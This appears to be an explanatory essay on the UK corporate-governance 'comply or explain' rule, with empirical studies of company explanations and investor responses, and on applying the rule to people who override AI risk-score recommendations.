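# Comply or explain as a rule for people who override AI recommendations

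## What is comply or explain, and how would it apply to a person who overrides an AI?

"Comply or explain" requires a person or organisation either to follow a stated standard or to give reasons for not following it. The rule comes from corporate governance, the way boards of directors run companies and answer to shareholders. The UK's governance code contains detailed rules called provisions, such as one that says a chair should leave within nine years of joining the board. A company listed in London may decline to follow a provision if its annual report names the provision and gives the company's reasons.

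The same rule could govern people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. For example, a child-protection caseworker might receive a suggested action along with a risk score, which is a number or category from a statistical model that predicts an outcome such as harm to a child. Under comply or explain, the caseworker may take the suggested action, or do something else and record why. A decision that differs from the standard is called a departure, and a departure from a machine's advice is also called an override. The requirement to record reasons is called the duty to explain, which some courts already place on judges. The rule is attractive because a person keeps the power to decide and someone else can see how they used it.

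### Where the rule came from

In May 1991, after some large British companies had failed without warning, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine financial reporting and the accountability of boards. The bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's business empire collapsed while the committee was sitting. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a short Code of Best Practice. The Code recommended, among other things, that boards divide power between the chair and the chief executive and that every listed company have an audit committee.

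The committee wanted the Stock Exchange to require every listed company to state whether it complied with the Code and to give reasons where it did not. It did not want Parliament to turn the Code into law, because it thought a statute would set a minimum and boards would be more likely to obey its letter than its spirit. Companies were to follow the Code "in the light of their own particular circumstances" and put substance before form. A small listed company that could not yet meet some part of the Code could explain why. Allowing explanations addressed an old difficulty, which was that no single set of board rules fits a family-controlled retailer, a bank and a mining group equally well.

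In its 1992 report, the Cadbury Committee favored compliance over explanation. It told smaller companies to make full compliance their objective, asked large institutional shareholders to use their influence to see that companies complied, and warned that legislation would probably follow if they did not. Boards had to address individually each item they did not follow, but did not have to comment on each one they did. Later regulators came to describe an explanation as an equal alternative to compliance, but in the original report it looks more like a tolerated exception. Some of the rule's later problems may stem from that.

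The phrase came slightly later. Philip Shrives and Niamh Brennan, two professors who study company explanations, credit it in Board Agenda to William Kay, a *Financial Times* journalist. They also trace how the demands on companies grew. In 1992 a company owed its shareholders "reasons", by 1995 it had to "explain and justify", and from 2012 the FRC wanted explanations to be "convincing". Marco Becht, a Brussels professor of corporate governance, wrote in the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012) that every member state of the European Union and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the Cadbury Code.

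### How it works today

The current version, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), contains principles and provisions. The principles are broad, such as that the chair should show objective judgement throughout their time in the post. Companies must apply all of them and describe how. The provisions are specific, like the nine-year limit, and companies may depart from them, but a board that does so still has to satisfy the principle behind the provision. A board that keeps its chair for an eleventh year therefore has to explain how it knows that the chair is still objective.

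The Code has no legal force of its own, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, requires companies to report against it. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), part of the UK Listing Rules, a company must describe in its annual report how it has applied the principles, in enough detail for shareholders to judge. It must also state whether it complied with all relevant provisions throughout the year. If it did not, it must say which provisions it did not comply with and why, and for how long if the provision imposes a continuing requirement.

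The listing rule requires companies to give reasons but sets no standard for them. In *"Comply or Explain" and the Future of Nonfinancial Reporting*, Virginia Harper Ho (2017) describes a model in which a firm breaks the rules only if it neither follows the code nor adequately explains why. In Britain, it is mostly up to investors to judge whether an explanation is adequate. Auditors must review the compliance statement only where it concerns seven provisions, which cover whistleblowing, audit, risk and internal control, but not the chair's tenure. The FRC tells investors that they have every right to challenge an unconvincing explanation, but asks them not to evaluate explanations mechanically.

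### From the boardroom to the case file

The rule has five parts: a standard, someone free to depart from it, published reasons, a reader, and a consequence if the reasons fail to persuade. The reader is whoever has the job of examining the reasons and can act on them. Each part has a counterpart when a person decides with AI advice.

| Part of the rule | A company under the UK Code | A person deciding with AI advice |
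|---|---|---|
| Standard | A provision, such as the nine-year limit for chairs | The system's recommendation in one case |
| Someone free to depart | The board | A judge, doctor, caseworker or manager with authority to override |
| Published reasons | An explanation in the annual report | A note in the case file, or a choice from a menu on the screen |
| Reader | Shareholders and their advisers | A supervisor, regulator, appeal court or the affected person |
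| Consequence | Votes against directors, or a sale of shares | A reversed decision, a review of the person's work, or a correction to the system |

The second row needs more care than it may seem to. A board really is free to depart from a provision, since nobody can use the provision to force it to replace its chair, but an employee may be free to override an AI in policy and not in practice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of official policies on human oversight, found that those asking for "meaningful" human input tend to require three things of the reviewer: the competence and authority to override, enough understanding of the system to interpret its output, and attention to all the relevant information. Without these, a duty to explain can achieve little. For example, a caseworker who cannot tell what a score of 17 reflects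 will struggle to explain why it is wrong.

The principles have no obvious counterpart in the table. An AI recommendation usually doesn't state a broader aim, so someone reading the reasons for an override has no aim to judge them against unless the agency supplies one. The natural choice is the legal purpose of the decision, such as the safety of the child.

### Where the two differ

Provisions are general, and the drafters of the nine-year limit allowed departures from it because they knew nothing about any particular company. A recommendation concerns one case, and the model has already processed some of the details of that case. A board can easily explain a departure by saying that its circumstances are unusual, but this explanation carries less weight coming from a caseworker. The caseworker has to be more specific and point to a fact missing from the data, an error in it, or something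 the model leaves out altogether, like a grandmother who has just moved in.

Boards can also study the standard well in advance. The FRC's *Corporate Governance (overview)* lists major versions or revisions of the Code in 1998, 2003, 2010, 2018 and 2024, with a public consultation before the latest. Anyone can read a provision and the arguments for it. A person who overrides an AI often sees only a number and perhaps a few contributing factors, so they have to disagree with its conclusion without having seen the argument for it.

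A caseworker who overrides an AI may also have far more decisions to explain than a company board does. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) found that, among Britain's 350 largest listed companies, those that departed from the Code in 2011/12 departed from an average of two provisions. A board has a year to explain those two, with help from a company secretary and often lawyers. A caseworker may face dozens of recommendations a day. Suppose there are forty, the caseworker disagrees with one in ten, and a proper explanation takes ten minutes. Explaining then takes forty minutes of every working day, which the caseworker can avoid by always agreeing with the AI.

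An agency with a thousand recorded overrides can check whether its staff did better than the model, and on which kinds of case, at least where it later learns the outcome, whereas nobody can learn much from two departures a year. Overrides are also harder to hide than a company's departures from its code, because software can log every override automatically. Companies report on themselves, and the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several that declared full compliance while departing from a provision.

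The largest difference may be who reads the explanation. Shareholders have money at stake, and they can vote against directors or sell. The Cadbury Committee counted on this, and described the compliance statement as "a ready-made agenda" for shareholders to take up with boards. A company's explanation is also public, so journalists, rivals and academics can read it even if shareholders do not. A case file is usually confidential, and may have no reader unless someone appeals or something goes badly wrong. If someone does read it, that person is often the caseworker's own manager, who may have helped choose the system.

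### Leaning on the machine, or ignoring it

Whether a duty to explain helps depends on which mistake people are already making. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the usual definition from Mosier and co-authors, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows advice that is wrong. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing scenarios, correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

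Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. An example is a doctor who has seen the evidence that a model outperforms clinicians but still rejects its correct prediction on a hunch.

Researchers disagree about whether automation bias or aversion matters more. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, says automation bias is often the more dangerous error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, says aversion can do equal harm in practice. It also cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for today's AI systems, people will find it harder to catch the remaining errors as models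 improve.

A duty to explain departures makes rejecting advice extra work, but not accepting it. That is a sensible way to discourage doctors from overruling a good model on a hunch, but it doesn't directly address automation bias and may well make it worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which leaves some room for hope. But this rule holds people accountable only when they depart from the advice.

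### Two ways to fail

Over-compliance means following the standard when departing from it would have been better, because departing is more burdensome. A person departs only when the benefit they expect outweighs the burden of explaining, which includes time, embarrassment and the risk of blame. When they expect a smaller benefit, they follow a standard that they believe is wrong for the case. In automation bias, by contrast, the person does not notice that the advice is wrong, although both look the same in the records.

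Governance codes have long had this problem. In *Corporate governance in the UK is the comply-or-explain approach working?* (2005), Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno asked whether the British code had produced too much compliance and too few explanations. Becht wrote in the FRC's anniversary essays that having to explain causes embarrassment, and that embarrassing companies into conformity had put diversity in governance at risk. The FRC now says that some stakeholders have turned the Code into "a compliance exercise, from which companies feel they cannot depart".

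The other failure is boilerplate, standard wording that would fit any case and so gives the reader no information about this one. The FRC's examples of vague explanations include a board's statement that its non-executive directors "have determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively", which any board could write about any chair. The equivalent for an AI user is a menu option such as "professional judgement", which doesn't explain a particular override because it is true of all of them.

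The obvious fix for either failure tends to make the other worse. An agency that wants fewer empty explanations can demand longer ones, with evidence and a supervisor's signature, but this raises *c*, so people will override less often even when they are right. If the agency makes explaining quick and easy, people will override more often but give thinner reasons.

### What would make the accountability meaningful

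The duty to explain an override holds people to account only if they record their real reasons and someone reads and acts on them.

Real reasons are the considerations that led to the decision. Shrives and Brennan point out that a copied explanation represents someone else's thinking, and that managers may also invent one that bears no relation to reality. The FRC asks companies to explain in plain language, giving the context, a convincing rationale, the risks of departing from the code, what they are doing about those risks, and a timetable. Readers can use that list to spot boilerplate, but not a detailed and plausible story composed after the event. To detect that, they need independent information about the case, such as other documents in the file or notes the decision-maker made before seeing the recommendation.

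Reading override notes also takes time and knowledge. A supervisor who approves two hundred of them in one afternoon has not read them carefully, and the staff will soon realize this. Examining a small random sample properly would probably be more useful.

An agency's response to an explanation should depend on the quality of the reasons. Poor reasons might lead it to reverse the decision or have a supervisor talk to the caseworker. If caseworkers keep giving good reasons that involve the same missing fact, the agency might correct the model. Good reasons must also protect the person who gave them. In Harper Ho's account of the corporate rule, a company that explains itself adequately has complied. If an agency counts every override against the caseworker regardless of the explanation, *c* stays high and caseworkers will learn to follow the score.

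## When companies depart from a governance code, what do their explanations say?

Many of the explanations that companies publish give no reason that an outsider could check. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, three finance researchers at the London School of Economics, made an early and detailed count, which they circulated in 2005 and published in a journal in 2010. They read the annual reports of 245 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from December 1998 to June 2004, when a version of the British code called the Combined Code was in force. They left out banks and other financial companies, which have additional rules to follow. For each year they checked whether companies followed eight provisions, such as the one that separates the jobs of chair and chief executive. Companies followed the provision in 8,712 of 10,288 cases, about 85%, and departed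 from it in the other 1,576.

The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004. But companies often explained their departures poorly. They gave no reason for 17% of them, although the code required one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues sorted the rest by whether the text mentioned anything specific to the company that a reader could verify. Roughly six in ten of all departures came with a general explanation and two in ten with a specific one. The researchers did not assess whether the specific reasons made business sense, so two in ten is a generous estimate of how many departures had good explanations.

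BBA gave one of the better explanations in 1998. It had no senior independent director, the board member other than the chair to whom people can take their concerns. BBA explained that it had appointed three new non-executive directors (directors who do not manage the company) within the past year and wanted the board to settle before it chose one. A reader could check the appointments and ask a year later whether the board had settled. Reuters also had no senior independent director in 1999, and told its shareholders only that it considered one "unnecessary at present". Rentokil Initial defended long contracts for its executives as "in the best interests of the company". The supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors and no audit committee in 2004. It wrote in its report that the directors were "mindful" of the code and "regularly review the situation".

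The share of specific explanations rose after 2001, but mainly because companies with poor explanations began to comply sooner. A typical company kept the same kind of explanation, good or bad, until it complied. If shareholders had been pressing for better reasons, at least some companies would probably have moved from a vague explanation to a specific one, but Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not see this.

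### Other counts, other definitions

Shrives and Brennan compared explanations from 2004/5 and 2011/12 on seven characteristics: where the explanation appears in the report, whether it names the provision, whether the company copied it, how long it is, how hard it is to read, how specific it is, and whether the auditor commented. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts studied 257 of the largest listed companies in Britain and Germany for *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (2009). They started without a fixed list of categories and built one by reading 708 departures and comparing notes.

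| Study | Departures or explanations | No reason, or an inadequate one | General or empty reason | Reason specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, UK, 1998–2004 | 1,576 | 17% | about 60% | about 20% |
| Shrives and Brennan, UK, 2004/5 | 438 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Shrives and Brennan, UK, 2011/12 | 208 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Seidl and colleagues, UK, reports published in 2006 | about 140 | 15% | 9% | about 50% |
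| Seidl and colleagues, Germany, reports published in 2006 | about 570 | 39% | 9% | about 20% |

Estimates of how often British companies give specific reasons range from about 20% to about 50%, probably in large part because the researchers defined "specific" differently. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues required a circumstance that a reader could verify. Shrives and Brennan accepted relevant details such as a director's name or years of service. Seidl and colleagues looked only at the very largest British companies, and counted a reason as specific if it concerned the company's situation, such as a recent stock market listing. Any single percentage for "good" explanations, in governance or for AI overrides, depends mostly on the definition used.

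Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. The number of departures fell from 537 to 253 between Shrives and Brennan's two periods, but the share of specific explanations also fell slightly. That share rose from 39% to 51% among the hundred largest companies and fell from 47% to 35% among the next 250. The explanations were hard to read in both periods, scoring about 23 on average on the Flesch scale, where standard English scores 60 or more. Shrives and Brennan also counted passive sentences, because a company that writes "The Code has not been complied with" avoids telling readers who made the decision.

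The rows for Seidl and colleagues do not add up to 100% because some companies gave other kinds of answer. About 17% of the British explanations described what the company did instead, without giving a reason. If these also count as failures, the share of British departures without a proper reason rises from about a quarter to about two-fifths. In Germany the share was already almost half, partly because German law at the time required companies to disclose a departure but not to justify it, and only the code called for reasons. One German company, CeWe Color, said it was departing from a provision because it wished to keep its existing practice.

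Other companies argued that the provision itself was wrong. Such objections made up 7% of the British explanations and 19% of the German ones. Fresenius, for instance, declined to publish each manager's pay because it thought publication would limit its freedom to pay people according to performance. The Cadbury Committee had meant explanations for companies with unusual circumstances, whereas an objection of principle applies to every company. But Seidl and colleagues point out that such objections can still be useful to whoever writes the code. British companies persistently refused to follow a rule barring chairs from the committee that sets executive pay, and the drafters eventually changed the rule. Override notes could similarly help an agency find faults in an AI system. A caseworker who writes that the model always gives old police reports too much weight has said little about the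 family in question, but fifty such notes would give the agency a good reason to examine the model.

In *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts treated explanations as tactics for making a departure look legitimate, and grouped them into deficient explanations, appeals to the company's context, and objections of principle. In *Explanations for corporate governance non-compliance*, Shrives and Brennan later classified the rhetorical strategies companies use to persuade readers. On this view, a company writes an explanation to win acceptance, and whether the explanation also informs readers depends on what they will accept.

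### Evidence from the rest of Europe

The consultancy RiskMetrics Group examined explanations from 270 listed companies in 18 countries for the European Commission and judged most of them unsatisfactory (*Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, 2009). The FRC defended British practice in *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), reporting that its staff had looked informally at about 60 British annual reports and found "rather perfunctory" explanations in only a minority of cases. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying a European average to Britain, but an informal look at 60 reports is weaker evidence than the systematic counts above, which are less favourable.

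As Shrives and Brennan summarise it, Hooghiemstra (2012) scored 331 annual statements by Dutch companies from 2005 to 2009, giving one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for one specific to the firm. Companies gave less informative explanations when they had weaker boards, more debt, fewer financial analysts following them, or shares spread among many small owners. Some of this fits the idea that companies explain themselves better when somebody is likely to read the explanation, but it is only a correlation. In Germany, Seidl and colleagues instead suspected that a family that controls a company may prefer privacy and have no need of a public explanation.

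### From a poor explanation to a better one

The FRC reviewed a random sample of 100 British companies in 2020. It counted 74 departures and rated only four of the explanations as high quality. Sixteen companies had departed from Provision 9, under which a chair should be independent when appointed and should not also be chief executive. None of the sixteen gave a satisfactory explanation.

The FRC's guidance of March 2026 prints three such explanations as warnings. One is from the board that had determined that its chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". A second board described its chair's lack of independence as "fully explained and justified at the time of appointment", so readers would have to find an old report to learn the justification. A third supported its chair in order to keep the chair's skills and experience and to ensure continuity for customers, reasons that would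 apply to nearly any chair. All three examples had already appeared in the FRC's 2021 guidance, so they are poor evidence about what companies write today. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), which covers another 100 companies, found some explanations narrow and unclear and others highly transparent.

The FRC's five criteria for a good explanation are context, rationale, risks, timetable and plain language. To meet them, a company should also name the provision and describe what it does instead. If its chair is not independent, it should say why a new, independent chair might not serve it as well. In 2021 the FRC expected companies to address all five criteria. It now calls them a helpful checklist and lets companies decide how far each one applies. Here is how the explanation about skills and continuity might look if it met them, with invented facts:

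> We did not follow Provision 9 this year. Our chair was not independent when we appointed her in March 2025, because until 2023 she ran the company that supplies most of our engines. We are moving to a new supplier, and neither of the independent candidates we interviewed had managed a change like this. She could favor her old company, so she leaves the meeting whenever we discuss its contracts, and the senior independent director chairs that discussion. We will finish the move in 2027 and appoint an independent chair that year.

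Shareholders can check the chair's career, ask how often she left the room, and see whether the company has a new chair in 2027. They can also argue that the company should have hired her as an adviser and found someone else to lead the board. The original explanation contained no claim specific enough to dispute.

The same is true of an explanation that the FRC offers as a stronger example in its 2025 review. A board should have an outsider help to review its performance at least every three years. The board in the example was due to do this in 2021, but each year it decided that recent changes in its membership would make an outside review of little use. It carried out internal reviews with the help of a survey firm, and promised to decide in 2025 what to do next. The detail makes this explanation more informative than a sentence about an anonymous questionnaire, but doesn't necessarily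 make the case for departing stronger. Readers can also see from it that the board has put off the outside review for several years and has not committed to holding one.

The Accountant, a trade publication, reports that the European Commission, in its recommendation on explanations, also asks companies to state how they decided to depart from the code. The FRC's list does not include this. It would be worth requiring for AI overrides, because it matters a good deal whether the caseworker visited the home before rejecting the score or merely found the score surprising. The explanation could still be short. Instead of "professional judgement", the caseworker might write that the score counts two reports about a man who moved out in April, that a visit on Tuesday confirmed this, that he could come back, and that another visit will follow in two weeks.

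### When a short explanation is enough

Length is an unreliable guide to the quality of an explanation. Shrives and Brennan treated 100 to 199 words as the best range and concluded from a pilot study of 20 companies that fewer than 30 words could not describe a departure adequately. About 12% of the explanations from 2011/12 fell below that limit. They admit that the length categories are somewhat arbitrary, and a company could write an adequate explanation in 19 words: "A director died in June, leaving two independent members on our audit committee. We appointed a third in September." This gives the cause of the departure, what it was and when it ended.

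Temporary circumstances, such as a director leaving early because of ill health, were the most common type of explanation in Seidl and colleagues' British sample, at 24%. The FRC accepts that companies should find it easy to explain an unavoidable departure from the code, and asks for more detail when a departure is indefinite. Its model explanation, from Rolls-Royce, concerns a director who left the board and the colleague who took over her committee.

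A temporary departure still needs a reason. Shrives and Brennan found that some companies that fixed the problem by the end of the year explained nothing, even though the code applies to the whole year. An explanation should be full enough that the reader doesn't have to ask a further question. "The system has the wrong date of birth" may be enough to explain an override, and an agency that set a minimum length for override notes would only encourage caseworkers to pad them.

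### Why companies write boilerplate

Lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording. *Study on the effectiveness of the framework for corporate governance* (Thomadakis, Sproge and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules in ten EU countries, all of which use comply or explain and punish directors for false reporting, with fines and prison terms of up to eight years. A specific explanation contains facts that may turn out to be wrong, whereas it is very hard to prove that a board did not believe a departure was in the company's best interests.

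Copying is another likely cause, though the direct evidence for it is limited. Shrives and Brennan ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through Turnitin, software that universities use to detect plagiarism. Twelve partly matched explanations from other companies, but the shared words came mostly from the code itself rather than the companies' reasons. Shrives and Brennan also found that some companies repeated their own explanations from year to year. Seidl and colleagues reported from later interviews that companies look to others of similar size when they write their statements. Such imitation could spread a style of explanation without producing matching sentences that software would detect.

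Neither of these causes explains why some companies gave no reason. They may have stayed silent because nobody penalized them for it. Auditors had to review compliance with only nine provisions and did not have to assess the explanations. No auditor raised a concern in either of the periods Shrives and Brennan studied, and a few cited an out-of-date version of the code. According to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, shareholders seemed indifferent to the quality of explanations. A company could therefore expect much the same response to a careful explanation as to an empty one.

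A detailed explanation could hurt a company by drawing attention to the departure. Duhamel (2015), in *The "Comply or Explain" Approach as a Pascalian Wager*, argues that companies cannot predict how investors will react to a departure, so they avoid departing and give poor, stereotyped explanations when they do. In the Netherlands, *Uniformity as response to soft law* found that 126 listed firms mostly complied with the code, possibly because they feared damaging their reputation. Belgian companies also explain few departures and make little use of the flexibility they have, according to GUBERNA's *About the monitoring studies*, which summarises the 2023 edition of a regular survey.

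A board may leave its real reasons out of the published explanation because it has already given them to its main shareholders in a private meeting. Seidl and colleagues could not rule this out. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues argue that a company that has already persuaded its largest shareholders could publish the same reasons at little extra cost, and that telling only some shareholders carries legal risks. The excuse would be even weaker for a caseworker who overrides an AI recommendation and explains the decision to a supervisor in a meeting, because the affected family was probably not there.

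### Departures that nobody declares

Some companies claim to follow a provision when they do not. In its 2020 sample, the FRC found several that had not acknowledged departures, including some that claimed full compliance. One company's chair had been on the board for more than 20 years, but the company did not report a departure from the nine-year limit. Other cases were less blatant. Some companies described the interests of employees and customers but not how the board had taken them into account, which the provision also requires. Some had no policy on how long directors must keep their shares after leaving, and reported no departure. A few of these boards may have misread the code. The FRC was still finding false claims of full compliance when it revised its guidance in 2026.

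A company that hides its departure from the code gives no explanation, so no test of wording can catch it. Hidden departures also distort the research. Shrives and Brennan excluded every company that claimed full compliance, and Seidl and colleagues analysed only declared departures. When a company with a weak excuse hides its departure, the average quality of the remaining explanations goes up. Hidden departures may also account for part of the rise in reported compliance.

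To find an undeclared departure, someone has to compare the company's claim with another fact, such as the date the chair joined the board. Software that logs every override makes it harder for people who use an AI system to hide one, but they may have another way to avoid explaining. A caseworker who can edit the inputs to a score can change them until the system recommends what the caseworker had already decided. The log would then show agreement, and the agency would discover the departure only by checking the inputs against the rest of the file.

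## Do investors judge the explanation, or only the departure?

In theory, shareholders respond to weak reasons by voting against directors, complaining to the board in private, or selling their shares, which lowers the price. Investors who behave like this should treat a company that departs for good reasons about as well as one that complies, and penalize only companies with poor reasons. If investors only count departures, good reasons should make no difference. They may also ignore both the departure and the reasons as long as profits are good.

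Most of the British evidence suggests that investors count departures or watch profits. The Canadian evidence is more encouraging, because the wording of an explanation seems to have affected some votes there.

### Tolerated while the shares did well

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *"Comply or Explain"*, looked at "serial non-compliers", British companies that departed from the code year after year. Investors seemed to tolerate these departures because the shares were doing well rather than because of the written explanations. MacNeil and Li did not code the explanations systematically, so their work is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

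Shareholders in Morrison, the supermarket chain, acted on its lack of non-executive directors only after profits fell. They had known about the board all along but, according to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, apparently did not object while the company prospered. In 2004 Morrison bought its rival Safeway, and in July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed, and by July 2005 its shares had fallen nearly 40% behind the index of the hundred largest companies. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

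Ronoowah and Seetanah (2024), in *Governance disclosure quality and firm performance*, similarly concluded that investors in an emerging economy seem to care more about "comply or perform" than about "comply or explain".

### Do companies with good explanations do better?

Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno, who had worked with Faure-Grimaud on the British count of explanations, later asked whether companies with better explanations also earned more. Their study, "One Size Does Not Fit All, After All", is a chapter of Arcot (2007), *Essays in Corporate Finance*. They scored the same 245 companies from zero to five on each of eight provisions. A company got five points for complying or for departing with a specific reason that fitted its circumstances, one to four for a weaker explanation, and zero for departing without any explanation.

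Arcot and Bruno compared these scores with the next year's return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax divided by the company's total assets. They subtracted the industry median from each company's return to allow for differences between industries. Compliance alone had no clear link with profits, but a rise of about five points in the full score was associated with a return on assets 0.7 percentage points higher. The average company's return was 4.9 percentage points above its industry's median. Comparisons between groups of companies gave less clear results.

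| Companies compared | Difference in next year's return on assets | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliers against all companies that depart | 0.3 points lower | Could be chance |
| Departers with good reasons throughout against all other companies | 2.6 points higher | Fairly strong |
| Departers with good reasons throughout against full compliers | 2.5 points higher | Weak |
| Departers with good reasons throughout against other departers | 2.6 points higher | Could be chance |
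| Departers with good reasons throughout against companies that always complied | 0.7 points higher | Could be chance |
| Departers with at least one missing or empty reason against all other companies | 1.3 points lower | Weak |

Only 55 of the 1,282 annual reports, from about nine companies a year, gave good reasons for every departure. That is too few to show reliably that these companies did better than those with worse reasons. Arcot and Bruno also tried a looser definition of a good explanation, which 158 reports met. The advantage over all other companies then fell to 2.0 points. Companies that switched to full compliance during the period earned less than those that had always complied, even after they switched. This is a reason to doubt that compliance improves a company, though struggling companies may have come under more pressure to comply.

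Arcot and Bruno also looked at share prices, because a link with profits does not show that investors read the explanations. If investors had read good explanations and believed them, they would have bid the shares up soon after the annual report came out, and later buyers would have earned nothing extra. Instead, the companies with good reasons went on to return about 1.3% a month (about 17% a year) more than full compliers, after adjustments for size, valuation and recent price trends. Arcot and Bruno concluded that investors were monitoring compliance and overlooking the explanations. This may be right, but the group had only nine companies, so two or three lucky ones could produce the whole gap.

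Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had reported a similar result from a broader comparison. They put companies that complied or gave specific reasons in one portfolio, and companies that gave general reasons or none in another. The first portfolio returned 5% more a year, and over 12% more after adjusting for size and valuation. They did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising. When Arcot and Bruno adjusted for it and divided companies into high and low scorers, they found no clear difference in returns. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence that good explanations raise returns.

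### Evidence from Canada, Denmark and Germany

Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, gave explanations more credit. They scored Canadian companies on 47 recommended practices, giving nothing for an unexplained departure, one point for compliance, and two points for explaining how an alternative achieved the same aim. Companies with higher scores had a clearly higher Tobin's Q (market value relative to the value of assets) and slightly higher returns on equity. Both links weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio counted explained alternatives as non-compliance.

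This is some of the best evidence that investors value a well-explained departure. But Canadian investors may have had few alternatives to companies with departures, because fewer than 7% of the companies followed all 47 practices. The scoring is also based on the assumption that an explained alternative is better than compliance, and a board could earn the two points through a good lawyer's drafting as well as through careful thought.

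*Firm performance and comply or explain disclosure in corporate governance* (Rose, 2016) scored listed Danish companies on how fully they complied or explained. Companies with higher scores had higher returns on equity and on assets. The link held for the recommendations on board composition and pay but not for those on risk management and internal controls. Because the score combines complying and explaining, it is hard to tell which of the two was linked to higher returns.

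German officials expected investors to enforce their corporate governance code through share prices. Gerhard Cromme, who chaired the commission that wrote it, predicted in 2001 that the capital market would punish companies that did not comply. When companies published their first declarations of compliance in late 2002, returns in the surrounding days were not unusual for the 145 companies with a known publication date and no other major news. Returns also did not differ clearly between the 46 companies with at most two departures from the code and the 42 with six or more. Over the next three years, neither the level of compliance nor changes in it had any detectable effect on returns. Investors may already have known how these companies were run, in which case they learned nothing new from the declarations.

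Goncharov, Werner and Zimmermann (2006), in *Does compliance with the German Corporate Governance Code have an impact on stock valuation?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 61 large companies from two German share indices and found that investors put a higher value on companies that declared more compliance. They took this as evidence of market pressure to adopt the code. The sample was small, and it is harder to establish cause from a company's value than from a price change on a known day, so the lack of any reaction in 2002 seems the stronger evidence. These German comparisons also counted departures without examining the reasons for them, so even if Goncharov and colleagues are right that investors reward compliance, their result does not show that investors reward a good explanation.

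### Well-run companies may explain better

A capable board is likely to choose good managers, think carefully about its own structure and describe that structure clearly. Its company would then have both high profits and good explanations, even if no investor read the explanations. Profits could also lead to better explanations, since a profitable company can afford more staff to write its annual report and has less to hide.

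Arcot and Bruno tried to deal with this by comparing explanations with the following year's profits, adjusted for size, debt and growth. They also checked whether past profits predicted later scores and found that they did not. But they acknowledge that they could not rule out boards changing their governance because they expected bad results. To do so, they would have needed an event that changed companies' explanations without affecting profits in any other way, and they had none.

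Ownership complicates the comparison further. A family that owns 60% of a company can question its managers directly, so it has less need for independent directors. Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, found that companies with a dominant shareholder departed from standard practice more often but did not perform worse. In Germany, Rapp, Schmid and Wolff (2012) found that high compliance helped companies with many small owners and harmed those with a dominant one. An investor who counts departures would rate the family company lower for arrangements that may suit it.

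### Votes against the people who wrote the explanation

Votes are more direct evidence than profits, because investors cast them against a particular person. Since the end of 2014, Canadian companies have had to disclose whether they have a policy and a target for women on the board, and explain if they do not. In *The Impact of a Principles-Based Approach to Director Gender Diversity*, Bakke, Field and colleagues (2026) found that shareholders of companies with all-male boards cast more votes against the chair of the nominating committee, or withheld more, when the company had dismissed targets as unnecessary or inappropriate. Shareholders therefore seem to have responded to the wording of the disclosure as well as the number of women.

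Investors also raised the subject in private. Bakke and colleagues obtained records of meetings held by the Canadian Coalition for Good Governance, a group of 51 large investors. No meeting before 2012 covered women on boards. In 2014, 27 of 36 meetings did, and in 15 of them the company brought it up. Women had held about 10% of Canadian board seats, and in the two years after the rule their share rose by roughly four percentage points more than at similar American companies. By 2018 fewer than 7% of companies were still only explaining why they had done nothing.

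So investors can respond to an explanation when they care about the subject. Being able to count the women on a board also helped, since that is much easier than judging whether a chair is still objective after eleven years. It is less clear whether investors were judging the quality of the reasons. They may have been voting against the company's position on targets, in which case a careful argument against targets would have lost as many votes as a careless one. Shareholders also became more likely to vote against nominating chairs simply because the board lacked women.

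### Proxy advisers and voting rules

Large investors often use proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote on resolutions at company meetings. An adviser typically publishes a policy in advance and applies it to thousands of companies, many of which meet within the same few weeks. The policy might, for example, recommend a vote against any chair who has served more than nine years. An analyst can apply that rule without reading the company's explanation, unless the policy allows for exceptions.

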